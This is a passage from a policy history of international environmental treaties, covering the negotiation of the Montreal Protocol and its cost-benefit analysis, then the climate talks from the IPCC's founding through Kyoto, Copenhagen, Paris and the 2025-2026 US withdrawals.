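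The assessment therefore strongly supported a freeze but not, by itself, deep cuts. Governments that wanted more than a freeze had to argue from caution. They said that because some CFCs last for a century or longer, waiting for proof would only make later measures more expensive. In the protocol talks that followed, the Europeans proposed a freeze, the weakest limit consistent with the assessment their own Commission had sponsored, and continued to resist reductions.

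### American industry accepts controls

In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, announced that it would accept international controls. DuPont endorsed a worldwide freeze as a precaution but still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent hazard. Formal negotiations on the protocol opened three months later.

Sunstein lists several possible motives without choosing between them. American producers had made significant progress on safer substitutes and expected to do well in a market for them. CFCs were not especially profitable, and they were bad for a company's reputation. DuPont warned that unless participation was as broad as possible, manufacturers outside the treaty would take over the CFC business. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

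Barrett developed the commercial argument in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009). The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty created a market for these as it closed the market for CFCs. He called the conditions for an ozone treaty "unusually favorable".

This is good evidence that agreement follows a fall in cost, since a major producer relaxed its opposition before formal talks began. But the substitutes, though promising, were not ready. Benedick told the Senate that the best available technology could not at first meet the 1987 targets, and that the treaty made research profitable by assuring companies that the CFC market would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. By 1986 the cost of limits had fallen enough for American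 industry to stop fighting them, and it fell much further because governments adopted them.

### The negotiations of 1986 and 1987

The American government set its objectives in a State Department document of 28 November 1986, which a memorandum released by the Reagan Library (2024) summarises. The government wanted an early freeze, followed by long-term reductions of up to 95%, leaving only limited uses with no commercial substitute. It also wanted regular reviews of the science, so that the parties could add or remove chemicals and change the schedule. Negotiators met in December 1986 and again in February and April 1987.

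Opponents in Washington then attacked the position. Officials in the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and regulation, thought a freeze might be justified but reductions were not. Some opponents of controls tried to have Benedick removed. They also claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses, and scientists, Congress and the press ridiculed them for it. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50%, and eventually the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

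According to a participant quoted by Sunstein, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers broke the deadlock. The economists concluded that the monetary value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, by either the industry's or the EPA's estimate of that cost. Reagan then personally confirmed the strong American position. The State Department had set its target of up to 95% several months before the study, so the study saved an existing policy.

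Abroad, Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway backed strict controls. France, Italy and Britain led the European Community's resistance, and Japan and the Soviet Union also opposed the American proposals. Most other governments knew or cared little about the problem. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that it was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of the world's CFCs.

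UNEP's executive director, the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, announced that governments would sign a protocol in the autumn of 1987. He held informal private talks and made proposals based on what reluctant delegates had told him in confidence. The final 50% cut lay between the 95% cut the Americans wanted and the freeze the Europeans wanted. This somewhat resembles a great-power deal, because the outcome depended on a compromise between the two largest blocs of producers. But unlike the American-Soviet draft on biological weapons, the compromise emerged within the UN talks, with the head of a UN agency as broker.

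### What the Montreal Protocol required

More than sixty countries met in Montreal on 8 September 1987. On 16 September, 24 of them and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), a study of the costs and benefits of carrying out the treaty, sets out the schedule. The parties would freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. They would also freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, at the 1986 level from about 1992.

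According to a summary by the Clinton White House, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay compliance for ten years. They could increase their use up to that level to meet basic domestic needs, but would then have to halve it over the following decade. Rich countries wanted developing countries in the treaty because production might otherwise move there, leaving the atmosphere no better off.

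The protocol also penalised countries for staying out. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Restrictions on products containing the chemicals, and possibly on products made with them, were to follow. Florian Jehn explains in a 2026 blog post summarising the research that this pressure grew over time because, once the main producers had joined, a country outside the treaty could barely obtain the chemicals and risked losing export markets for goods such as refrigerators. This gave a reason to join to states that would otherwise have preferred to let others make the sacrifice.

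This arrangement relied on the small number of manufacturers, only 15 by a count the Stimson Center cites. Parties reported their own production and trade figures each year, and the treaty gave no body the right to inspect the manufacturers' factories. Parties needed several more years to negotiate how to deal with a country that broke the rules. The trade measures supplied much of the enforcement that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks.

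Another rule kept governments from being bound before their competitors. The protocol would enter into force only when ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Any bloc with more than a third of consumption could therefore keep the treaty from taking effect by staying out. The Stimson Center puts the American share of consumption in the early days of the issue at about one-third, and European use was also very large. In practice, neither side could be bound without the other. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, fifteen and a half months after the signing.

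Finally, the protocol required a review of its limits at least every four years, based on reports by expert panels. Because negotiators expected the treaty to change, they found it easier to accept an opening figure that satisfied neither side.

### The American costs and benefits

The EPA published its final analysis in August 1988, when it issued the rules implementing the protocol in the United States. Barrett reprinted the main figures in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, which is also the source of the figures cited earlier from Sunstein. The agency compared several policies with a future in which no country controlled the chemicals. The table shows four of these policies, in billions of 1985 dollars, counting only benefits and costs to the United States.

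| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties freeze CFCs | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| All parties cut CFCs by 50% | 3,488 | 13 | 3,475 |
| All parties cut CFCs by 50% and freeze halons (the Montreal terms) | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States alone follows the Montreal terms | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

To estimate the benefits, the EPA first projected that use of the chemicals would grow until 2050 and then level off. In atmospheric models, this growth shrank the ozone layer by half or more by the end of the twenty-first century. The agency estimated that the extra ultraviolet radiation would cause about 3.7 million additional deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075. It valued each death avoided at $3 million and discounted future benefits by 2% a year. Avoided skin cancers make up nearly all of the total, though the agency also counted cataracts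 and damage to crops and fisheries.

For the United States, the benefits of the Montreal Protocol are about 170 times the costs. If the country acted alone, the benefits would still be some 65 times the costs, but it would mostly delay ozone loss rather than prevent it. Sunstein reports projections that by 2050 the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7% without controls, by 10.4% if only the United States acted, and by 1.9% under the protocol. By 2100 the figures would be 50%, 49% and 1.2%. Growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals in other countries would eventually cancel almost everything the United States had achieved alone. The benefits of acting alone are still large because many Americans would live out their lives during the decades of delay.

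The United States thus had no incentive to cheat, so verification caused little trouble on the American side. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because it would gain about two and a half times as much if other countries cut too.

In the first row of the table, a freeze alone, which the Europeans wanted, would have brought the United States about 93% of the benefits of the Montreal terms at a third of the cost. Going from a freeze to the Montreal terms was still well worth doing, since it added $261 billion in benefits for another $14 billion. But by these figures, the 1987 dispute over whether to adopt a freeze or a 50% cut concerned only a small part of the benefits. Most of the gain came from stopping growth, as the 1986 assessment had implied.

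The estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The $21 billion estimate assumes that industry would adopt new techniques quickly. The EPA gave a range of $24 billion to $65 billion for the strictest policy it studied. It also found that, with a 6% discount rate, the value of the cancer deaths avoided under the Montreal terms was still about 12 times the costs.

Barrett's book gives a rougher worldwide estimate, which builds on a 1997 Canadian study. It puts the benefits between 1987 and 2060 at about $1,130 billion and the costs at $235 billion. These worldwide benefits are less than a third of what the EPA had calculated for the United States alone. The worldwide estimate stops earlier, counts far fewer avoided deaths, and values each at about $1 million. Its ratio of benefits to costs is close to 5, compared with the EPA's 170. The treaty's benefits far exceeded its costs on either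 estimate, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

The EPA released a preliminary analysis in December 1987 and the final one eight months later, so delegates in Montreal had neither. The table therefore can't show that cost-benefit reasoning affected the treaty. The evidence that it did is an earlier study by the Council of Economic Advisers, which came to a similar conclusion and reached officials while they were still arguing.

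### The dispute over the ozone hole

Many accounts treat the discovery of the ozone hole as the turning point. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the Montreal Protocol as "spurred on" by the discovery. Goodman and Bogart's teaching case, *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, says it prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with industry and foreign governments. Sunstein quotes a study of British policy that says the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations". These accounts support the view that talks need a focal crisis.

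Benedick disagrees. He recalls that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that did not fit the models of ozone depletion and might have had natural causes. On his account, the case for controls rested on unproven theories about the future. In a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, he dated the proof that CFCs had caused the hole to March 1988, six months after the protocol was signed. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter in Parson's history, supports him on this point. It describes two disturbing claims that researchers made in 1985, one about extreme seasonal losses in Antarctica and the other about large losses worldwide, which scientists did not resolve until the year after the protocol.

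The ozone hole could have influenced delegates even though they lacked proof of its cause, because governments can respond to a frightening event before anyone has explained it. A better test of its influence is which governments changed their positions after May 1985, and how soon.

After the discovery of the ozone hole, the British government cut off the money for the research and kept opposing strict controls for two more years. The European Community went to Montreal asking for a freeze. The American government had supported international controls since 1983, well before the discovery, and the Toronto Group had secured its mandate for a protocol in March 1985. The American cost-benefit figures did not depend on the hole either. Even in August 1988, the EPA left the latest findings about it out of its calculations because they had come too late for the agency to consider fully.

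As a focal crisis, the hole probably mattered most inside the United States, the leading advocate of limits. People could easily picture it and connect it with skin cancer. DuPont announced its support for a freeze the year after the discovery, and the Senate passed its resolution the year after that. If the hole made the company and the senators more willing to act, it strengthened officials who already wanted controls and were at risk of losing the argument in Washington. There is no comparable evidence that it moved the governments that were blocking agreement abroad.

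### From half to zero, 1988 to 1990

While delegates negotiated in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere on a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 airliner. About two weeks after the signing, they announced preliminary results showing high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far.

On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group convened by NASA, published its review of all the earlier measurements. It concluded that ozone over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons had caused the Antarctic hole. The models behind the Montreal Protocol had predicted neither loss, and so had probably underestimated the danger. Benedick explains that stabilising the chlorine and bromine already in the atmosphere would have made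 the Antarctic hole permanent. The Protocol's 50% cut was too small to repair it, because chlorine had to fall from three parts per billion to two, a level last seen in the early 1970s.

Within days, DuPont announced that it would phase out its production of CFCs. A scientific consensus and a treaty regulating the chemicals now largely met the conditions of its 1975 statement. The company also expected to sell the replacements, so the pledge does not show whether the science or the market mattered more. But DuPont had already made progress on substitutes by 1986 and had still supported only a freeze, so the new evidence is the most obvious reason it went further when it did.

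According to *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, these findings led to growing calls to abolish CFCs altogether. The parties first met in Helsinki in May 1989 and endorsed the expert reviews already under way. UNEP (1989) describes four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, with several hundred experts from developed and developing countries. The technology panel drew on people who worked in the affected industries, since much of what they knew was not yet in scientific journals. Barrett considers this one of the treaty's main strengths, because governments chose targets after hearing from those who would have to meet them. When the panels identified a workable alternative, the parties could phase out the chemical it replaced, and companies that expected this had a reason to look for more alternatives.

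The 1986 assessment had left room for disagreement over whether to freeze or cut CFCs. The later reports left much less, and the parties' positions changed quickly. In London in June 1990, they agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. The European Community, which had asked for a freeze three years earlier, now pressed for a clear timetable. ICI, the company behind much of the British resistance, had come to see commercial opportunities in substitutes. Europe's reversal followed both stronger science and better business prospects, and their effects are difficult to separate. Sunstein cites a study of British policy that emphasises the business prospects.

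The London meeting also dealt with the objection from poorer countries. The 1987 protocol had given them a grace period but little money, and India and China had stayed out. India worried that it would depend on foreign companies for the new technology, and those companies wanted to protect their patents. The London Amendment committed the richer parties to pay the agreed additional costs of compliance in developing countries and to transfer the best available substitutes to them quickly. The parties created the Multilateral Fund for this purpose. Some later accounts, including Sunstein's, describe the fund together with the 1987 terms, but it dates from 1990. Donors pledged $2.1 billion for 1991 to 2005, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

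The fund's voting rules gave neither side control. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. In a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Rowlands argued that an atmospheric treaty needs scientific consensus, tolerable costs at home and fairness between countries, and that none of these is sufficient alone. The 1987 protocol could start without India or China because their consumption was still small, but their use was rising and their factories could have supplied everyone else, so a complete phase-out could not last without them. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, the year the London Amendment entered into force.

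## The climate treaties, 1979 to 2026

Climate negotiators reached a framework convention faster than the ozone negotiators had, but in the 34 years since, they have never put a binding limit on the emissions of the United States or China, the two largest emitters.

Carbon dioxide and several other gases let sunlight through the atmosphere but hold back some of the heat the Earth gives off. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide, and in 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius worked out that this could warm the planet. Continuous measurements of the gas began only in the late 1950s. In 1979 WMO held the First World Climate Conference, which did not call for policy action but led to a research programme. Under that programme, WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, held workshops in Villach, Austria.

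### Villach and its advisory group

At the third workshop, in October 1985, the scientists agreed that in the first half of the twenty-first century the world could warm more than it ever had in human history. They also recommended that scientists and policymakers start examining possible responses together. Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just seen the ozone convention through at Vienna and wanted a climate convention straight away. He wrote to George Shultz, the American secretary of state, urging the United States to act.

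No talks followed for more than five years. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) argued that weak science was not the reason. By 1985 the scientific case on climate was probably at least as strong as the case on ozone had been at Vienna, where governments had signed a convention. But a serious response to warming could mean rebuilding the energy supply of every economy, and no group of governments pressed for action on climate as the Toronto Group had pressed for controls on CFCs. The scientists at Villach came mostly from developed countries and spoke only for themselves. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba on ozone, told Agrawala that climate change was political from the start, whereas ozone became political later.

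The three sponsors set up a small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986, with two experts chosen by each. The group had no budget and did not have to report to any government. One of its members, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". A foundation grant paid for workshops at Villach and Bellagio in 1987, where participants proposed that governments keep warming below 0.1°C per decade. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Neither proposal committed any government. Agrawala doubts that the science of the time could have justified a single worldwide threshold.

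### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

American agencies disagreed about how to answer Tolba's letter. The EPA and the State Department favoured a convention. The Department of Energy, which had its own climate assessment under way, rejected the Villach report as a basis for one because government officials had not prepared it. The Reagan White House thought the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. In 1986 the agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Department of Energy its official experts, the White House more time, and the EPA and the State Department a step towards a treaty.

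WMO's governing bodies adopted the American idea in the spring of 1987, and UNEP joined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) held its first session in November 1988, chaired by Bolin. Its members are states, which is unusual for a scientific body. In *Origin and Design*, a history of the choice to organize it this way, Skodvin found no precedent in earlier large environmental assessments.

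Skodvin suggests that the IPCC attracted the United States in large part because it offered more control over any discussion of cutting emissions, which had no other political forum in 1988. American officials obtained the chair of the IPCC's working group on policy responses and reportedly used it to argue that no urgent action was needed. They also wanted to keep Tolba from running the climate talks as he had run the ozone talks, because he had alienated American allies in Latin America. Developing countries wanted a seat for a different reason. In the mid-1980s, Bolin told a sceptical colleague that many of them did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers.

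The summer of 1988 was exceptionally hot and dry in the United States. In June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human activity was already warming the planet, and newspapers covered his testimony prominently. Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda*, counts the extreme weather among several developments, including the ozone agreement, that put climate on the international agenda by 1988. WMO had resolved to create the IPCC a year earlier, so the accounts that trace the panel to that summer's events are wrong. At most, the heat increased governments' interest in the panel.

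Michael Oppenheimer, who ran the atmosphere programme at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, later credited the panel's existence partly to a "miscalculation by the Reagan Administration". Officials who had hoped to postpone a treaty had helped create the panel, whose reports then provided the case for one.

### How the IPCC works

The panel reviews published work and does no research of its own. Each of its large assessments takes several years. Government representatives approve the outline in plenary session, and governments and organisations then nominate experts. The leaders of each working group pick teams from the nominees to write the chapters. Experts review the draft chapters first, and then governments and experts review them together. In the 1995 assessment, about 700 experts from 58 countries reviewed the volume on impacts in the first round alone.

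Governments accept the chapters of each volume, which can run to a thousand pages, as a whole. They approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, projecting each sentence on a screen and amending it until nobody objects. The lead authors are in the room and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence on whether people had already changed the climate. The delegates and authors tried many adjectives before settling on a "discernible" human influence.

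The procedure is slow, and Agrawala notes that many people regard the summaries as political bargains, which has at times hurt their credibility. But a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to dispute it in later negotiations. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the talks on the climate convention, thought the panel had taught many officials about the problem and so made them more willing to negotiate. People who propose an "IPCC for AI" usually have this feature in mind.

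### The framework convention of 1992

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, concluded that human emissions were substantially increasing the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would take immediate emissions cuts of more than 60%. The report added that observed warming was still within the range of natural variation, and that unequivocal detection of a human cause was probably at least ten years away. In December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a convention.

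The European Community wanted industrialised countries to bring their emissions back to the 1990 level by 2000. The United States, which emitted the most, refused any binding target, and President George H. W. Bush signalled that he might not attend the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro if the treaty contained one. In May 1992 the negotiators agreed that industrialised countries would adopt policies "with the aim of" returning to their 1990 levels. They put the end of the decade in a different paragraph, where they recognised only that a return to "earlier levels" by then would help. Even read together, the two paragraphs do not oblige any country to reach a particular level by a particular year.

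The treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, does require industrialised countries to report their emissions regularly, and the richest of them to help pay for developing countries' reporting. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it doesn't define that level. It also says that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all must act and the rich should act first.

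According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal, the United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify the UN climate convention, in 1992. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee attached an expectation that any later agreement with targets and timetables would come back to the Senate, and this expectation shaped the Paris Agreement 23 years later. The convention entered into force in March 1994. American emissions in 2000 were about 14% above their 1990 level.

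A shared assessment body therefore came before the convention, as the first explanation predicts. But even after the report, the United States, the most reluctant government, would not accept a binding emissions target, which was the most important point. The convention went about as far as the United States could go without changing its policies.

### The Berlin Mandate and the Senate

At the first yearly Conference of the Parties (COP), in Berlin in 1995, the parties to the convention agreed that its commitments were not adequate and gave themselves two years to negotiate limits for industrialised countries after 2000. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing countries in these talks. Developing countries had pointed out, as India and China had on ozone, that rich countries had caused most of the problem. The Montreal Protocol had delayed developing countries'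 limits by ten years, but the Berlin exemption had no end date.

The Clinton administration accepted this. In July 1996 it also announced that it would support binding targets. Its negotiator, Timothy Wirth, cited the IPCC's second report and its conclusion that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. This is the clearest case in the climate talks of a great power changing its position soon after an assessment and giving the assessment as its reason.

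A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution advised the president not to sign any protocol that limited industrialised countries' emissions unless it also set specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. It also advised him not to sign any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition directly contradicted the Berlin Mandate, under which American negotiators were working with the Kyoto conference five months away.

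The resolution had no legal force, and senators had different reasons for voting for it. Some wanted no treaty at all, while others wanted to strengthen the administration's bargaining position against China and India. This made little difference to the outcome, because the Kyoto conference kept the exemption.

### Kyoto's targets and the Russian veto

Delegates adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. Industrialised countries accepted limits on six greenhouse gases that averaged 5.2% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, while Australia could emit 8% more and Iceland 10% more. States that emitted less than their limits could sell the difference to others.

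Because targets were measured against 1990 emissions, countries with similar percentages accepted very different burdens. Russia's economy had collapsed after 1990, and its emissions in 1999 were 38% below the 1990 level, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*. Germany had closed much of East Germany's industry, and Britain was replacing coal with gas. For the United States, whose emissions had grown with its economy, a target of 7% below 1990 meant a cut of roughly 30% from the level forecast for 2010.

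The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. His administration argued that it would cost too much and that it unfairly let developing countries increase their emissions, as Physics Today's *Russia to ratify climate protocol* reports. The cost estimates that Sunstein collected supported the objection about cost.

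Article 25 set two conditions for the protocol to enter into force. At least 55 parties to the convention had to ratify it, which was easy, and they had to include industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1% of those emissions and Russia 17.4%.

| States that stay out | Share held by all the others | Can the protocol enter into force? |
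|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Yes |
| Russia only | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States only | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

While the United States was in the Kyoto Protocol, neither it nor Russia could block the treaty alone. After the United States left, the remaining states had only 8.9 percentage points more than the 55% of emissions needed for the treaty to take effect, and Russia held nearly twice that margin. A two-thirds threshold like the Montreal Protocol's would have let the United States stop the treaty by itself, because the other states held only 63.9%. The lower threshold let them go ahead without the largest emitter but gave Russia the final decision.

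### What Russia obtained

The other parties began making concessions within months of the American exit. At Marrakesh in November 2001 they nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for carbon taken up by its managed forests, to 33 million tonnes a year. In September 2002 the Russian prime minister promised ratification "in the very near future" at a meeting where a deputy economy minister warned that Russia lacked an economic interest in the protocol.

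That seemed odd, since Russia could meet its target without cutting emissions. It forecast that its 2012 emissions would be about 25% below its limit, and it could sell the unused allowance, which critics called "hot air" because buying it would not reduce emissions. But the United States had been the most likely large buyer, so its departure lowered the price Russia could expect. The treaty was therefore worth less to Russia than its officials had hoped, but it could not take effect without Russia.

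President Putin declined to set a date for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol when he opened a climate conference in Moscow in September 2003. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, said the protocol would doom Russia to poverty and later compared it to Auschwitz. He claimed that every 1% of economic growth raised emissions by 2%, but Russia's economy had grown by 30% between 1998 and 2003 with a much smaller rise in carbon dioxide emissions. In January 2004 Günter Verheugen, a European commissioner, told a committee of the German parliament that Russia seemed to want easier terms of entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in return for ratifying Kyoto.

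The European Union was by far Russia's largest trading partner, so its consent to Russia's WTO membership mattered most. The two sides finished their talks on membership on 21 May 2004, and Putin said the same day that European concessions would speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Physics Today reported that the Union had also hinted at visa-free travel for Russians. The cabinet approved the protocol in September, and the lower house voted for it by 334 to 73 on 22 October. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reports that Russia's ambassador delivered the ratification to the UN Secretary-General in Nairobi. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after it was adopted.

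Douma and Ratsiborinskaya conclude that Russia held out until it had enough political incentives from abroad, and that its hostility was in all likelihood a bargaining position. Putin's statements support this conclusion. No crisis preceded ratification, and Illarionov was still disputing the IPCC's findings in 2004. Russia gave the protocol the last ratification it needed in an exchange over trade, and its emissions limit was already loose. Russia joined the WTO in 2012 but never got the visa-free travel.

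Kyoto is the only climate treaty to have set binding numerical limits. It placed none on the United States, which had left, or on China, which was about to overtake the United States as the largest emitter. Canada, facing a large overshoot, withdrew in 2011. A second round of targets, agreed at Doha in 2012 without Russia, Japan or Canada, entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day that round ended.

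### Why Copenhagen failed

Governments agreed at Bali in 2007 to decide by December 2009, at the Copenhagen conference, what should follow Kyoto's first period. Conditions looked favourable. The IPCC had reported in 2007 that warming was "unequivocal" and very probably due mostly to human activity, and it had shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Barack Obama, who wanted a climate law, had replaced Bush as US president. More than 100 heads of state and government attended the Copenhagen conference.

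The dispute that began with the Berlin Mandate was still unresolved. Industrialised countries wanted one new treaty with obligations for the large developing countries. Developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, which bound only rich countries, and add a second set of Kyoto targets. Negotiators had worked on both tracks for two years and brought long drafts full of alternative wordings to Copenhagen. When the Guardian published a Danish compromise text in the first week, many developing countries concluded that the hosts meant to drop Kyoto, and they lost much of their trust in the chair.

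Neither the United States nor China, the two largest emitters, could offer a binding emissions target. The House of Representatives had narrowly passed a bill to cap American emissions in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Obama could offer only a cut of about 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, which depended on that bill. China offered to lower its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45%, which allowed its total emissions to keep rising. It refused international checks on measures it had paid for itself.

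On the last evening of the 2009 Copenhagen conference, Obama joined a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and the five agreed on a text of about three pages. The Copenhagen Accord recognised the aim of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to write their own pledges into an annex, and set a goal of $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. It contained no binding targets. Several governments, among them Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, objected that five leaders had written it behind closed doors. Because the conference decides by consensus, it only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

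Copenhagen counts against the simplest version of the great-power explanation. The powers reached an accord in the last hours, but the wider conference refused to adopt it. Copenhagen also counts against the assessment explanation, because the science was stronger and more widely accepted than it had been at Kyoto. At Cancún a year later, the parties adopted most of the accord's content over Bolivia's objection. At Durban in 2011, they set a 2015 deadline for negotiating an agreement "applicable to all Parties", and the wording of the Berlin Mandate's exemption did not return.

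### The US-China announcement of November 2014

Obama and President Xi Jinping announced their next climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014, thirteen months before the Paris conference. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to try to reach the peak earlier. It also intended to get around 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. The two governments promised more joint work on carbon capture, which stores the gas underground, and on cutting the chemicals that had replaced CFCs in refrigerators. Some of these replacements are powerful greenhouse gases.

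The two governments stated only what each "intends" to do, so the announcement bound neither. It mattered because each had long given the other's inaction as a reason for its own, which was the argument behind the Byrd-Hagel resolution. Now China had for the first time named a date after which its emissions would stop growing.

The announcement also addressed the dispute over how obligations should differ between rich and poor countries. It repeated the convention's phrase about common but differentiated responsibilities and added "in light of different national circumstances". This meant a country's obligations could depend on its present situation and not only on a list from 1992. The Paris Agreement uses almost the same words.

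The United States and China each promised something close to what they already had reason to do. American power stations were switching from coal to cheap shale gas, and in June 2014 the EPA had proposed limits on their emissions under the existing Clean Air Act, so Obama did not need a new law. China's government had declared a "war on pollution" that spring because of the smog over its cities, and burning less coal would reduce both smog and carbon emissions. Limiting emissions had become easier for both countries since Copenhagen, though probably not easy enough for either to accept a binding limit.

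### Which Paris duties are binding

More than 180 countries had submitted national targets by the time the Paris conference ended on 12 December 2015, and the agreement was built around them. The treaty is in force and legally binds its parties, but it lets each party choose its own target and does not require the party to meet it.

| Subject | What the Paris Agreement asks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
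| Having a target | Prepare and submit a national target, with a new one every five years | Binding |
| Size of the target | Each state decides; a new target "will" go beyond the last | An expectation, with no minimum |
| Meeting the target | Take domestic measures "with the aim of" achieving it | Binding to take measures, not to succeed |
| Reporting | Publish emissions and progress, and accept expert review | Binding |
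| Economy-wide cuts by developed countries | They "should" take the lead | Not binding |
| Money for developing countries | Developed countries "shall" provide it | Binding, but with no amount |

The conference nearly failed to reach agreement because the final draft said "shall" where the fifth row has "should". American lawyers noticed the word on the last afternoon. A new binding duty to cut emissions would have required the Senate's consent, which Obama could not get. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the French presidency that the United States could not join on those terms. A UN official then read out "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the text minutes later.

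The Paris Agreement sets a collective aim of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but it does not divide the necessary cuts among countries. The committee that oversees compliance must be "non-punitive", so a state that misses its target faces no penalty beyond other countries' criticism.

The Paris Agreement needed ratification by at least 55 parties accounting for at least 55% of global emissions to enter into force. The United States and China joined together in September 2016, with Obama acting on his own authority. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than a year after the Paris conference.

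The Paris Agreement fits the great-power explanation better than any other part of the climate record. The two largest emitters settled their differences first, and the conference adopted a text close to theirs. But to reach agreement, governments gave up the binding emissions targets of the Kyoto Protocol, and the binding commitments in Paris cover only procedure.

### The American withdrawals

President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump gave notice of a second withdrawal in January 2025. It took effect on 27 January 2026, the date set in the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025).

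On 7 January 2026 the administration announced that it would also leave 66 international organisations it called "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful". The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists the framework convention and the IPCC among them. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention. The UN received the US notification on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date the exit takes effect. The IPCC is not based on a treaty and has no notice period. By leaving it, the United States gives up the say in the panel's conclusions that it wanted for its own officials when it pressed for an intergovernmental body.

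Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat, responded in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that the United States had played a key role in creating both treaties because they served its interests. The US government officially skipped the COP in Antalya in November 2026, for the second year in a row, but Democratic governors and members of Congress promised there that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement, as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*.

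The exit from the convention makes that promise harder to keep. Only parties to the convention can be parties to the Paris Agreement, so after February 2027 a new president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement. Lawyers disagree on whether rejoining the convention would take a new two-thirds vote in the Senate or whether the Senate's 1992 consent still stands. A lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, called such a vote nearly impossible to win, but the group maintains that the next president could reverse the withdrawal without Congress.

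### The gap between pledges and targets

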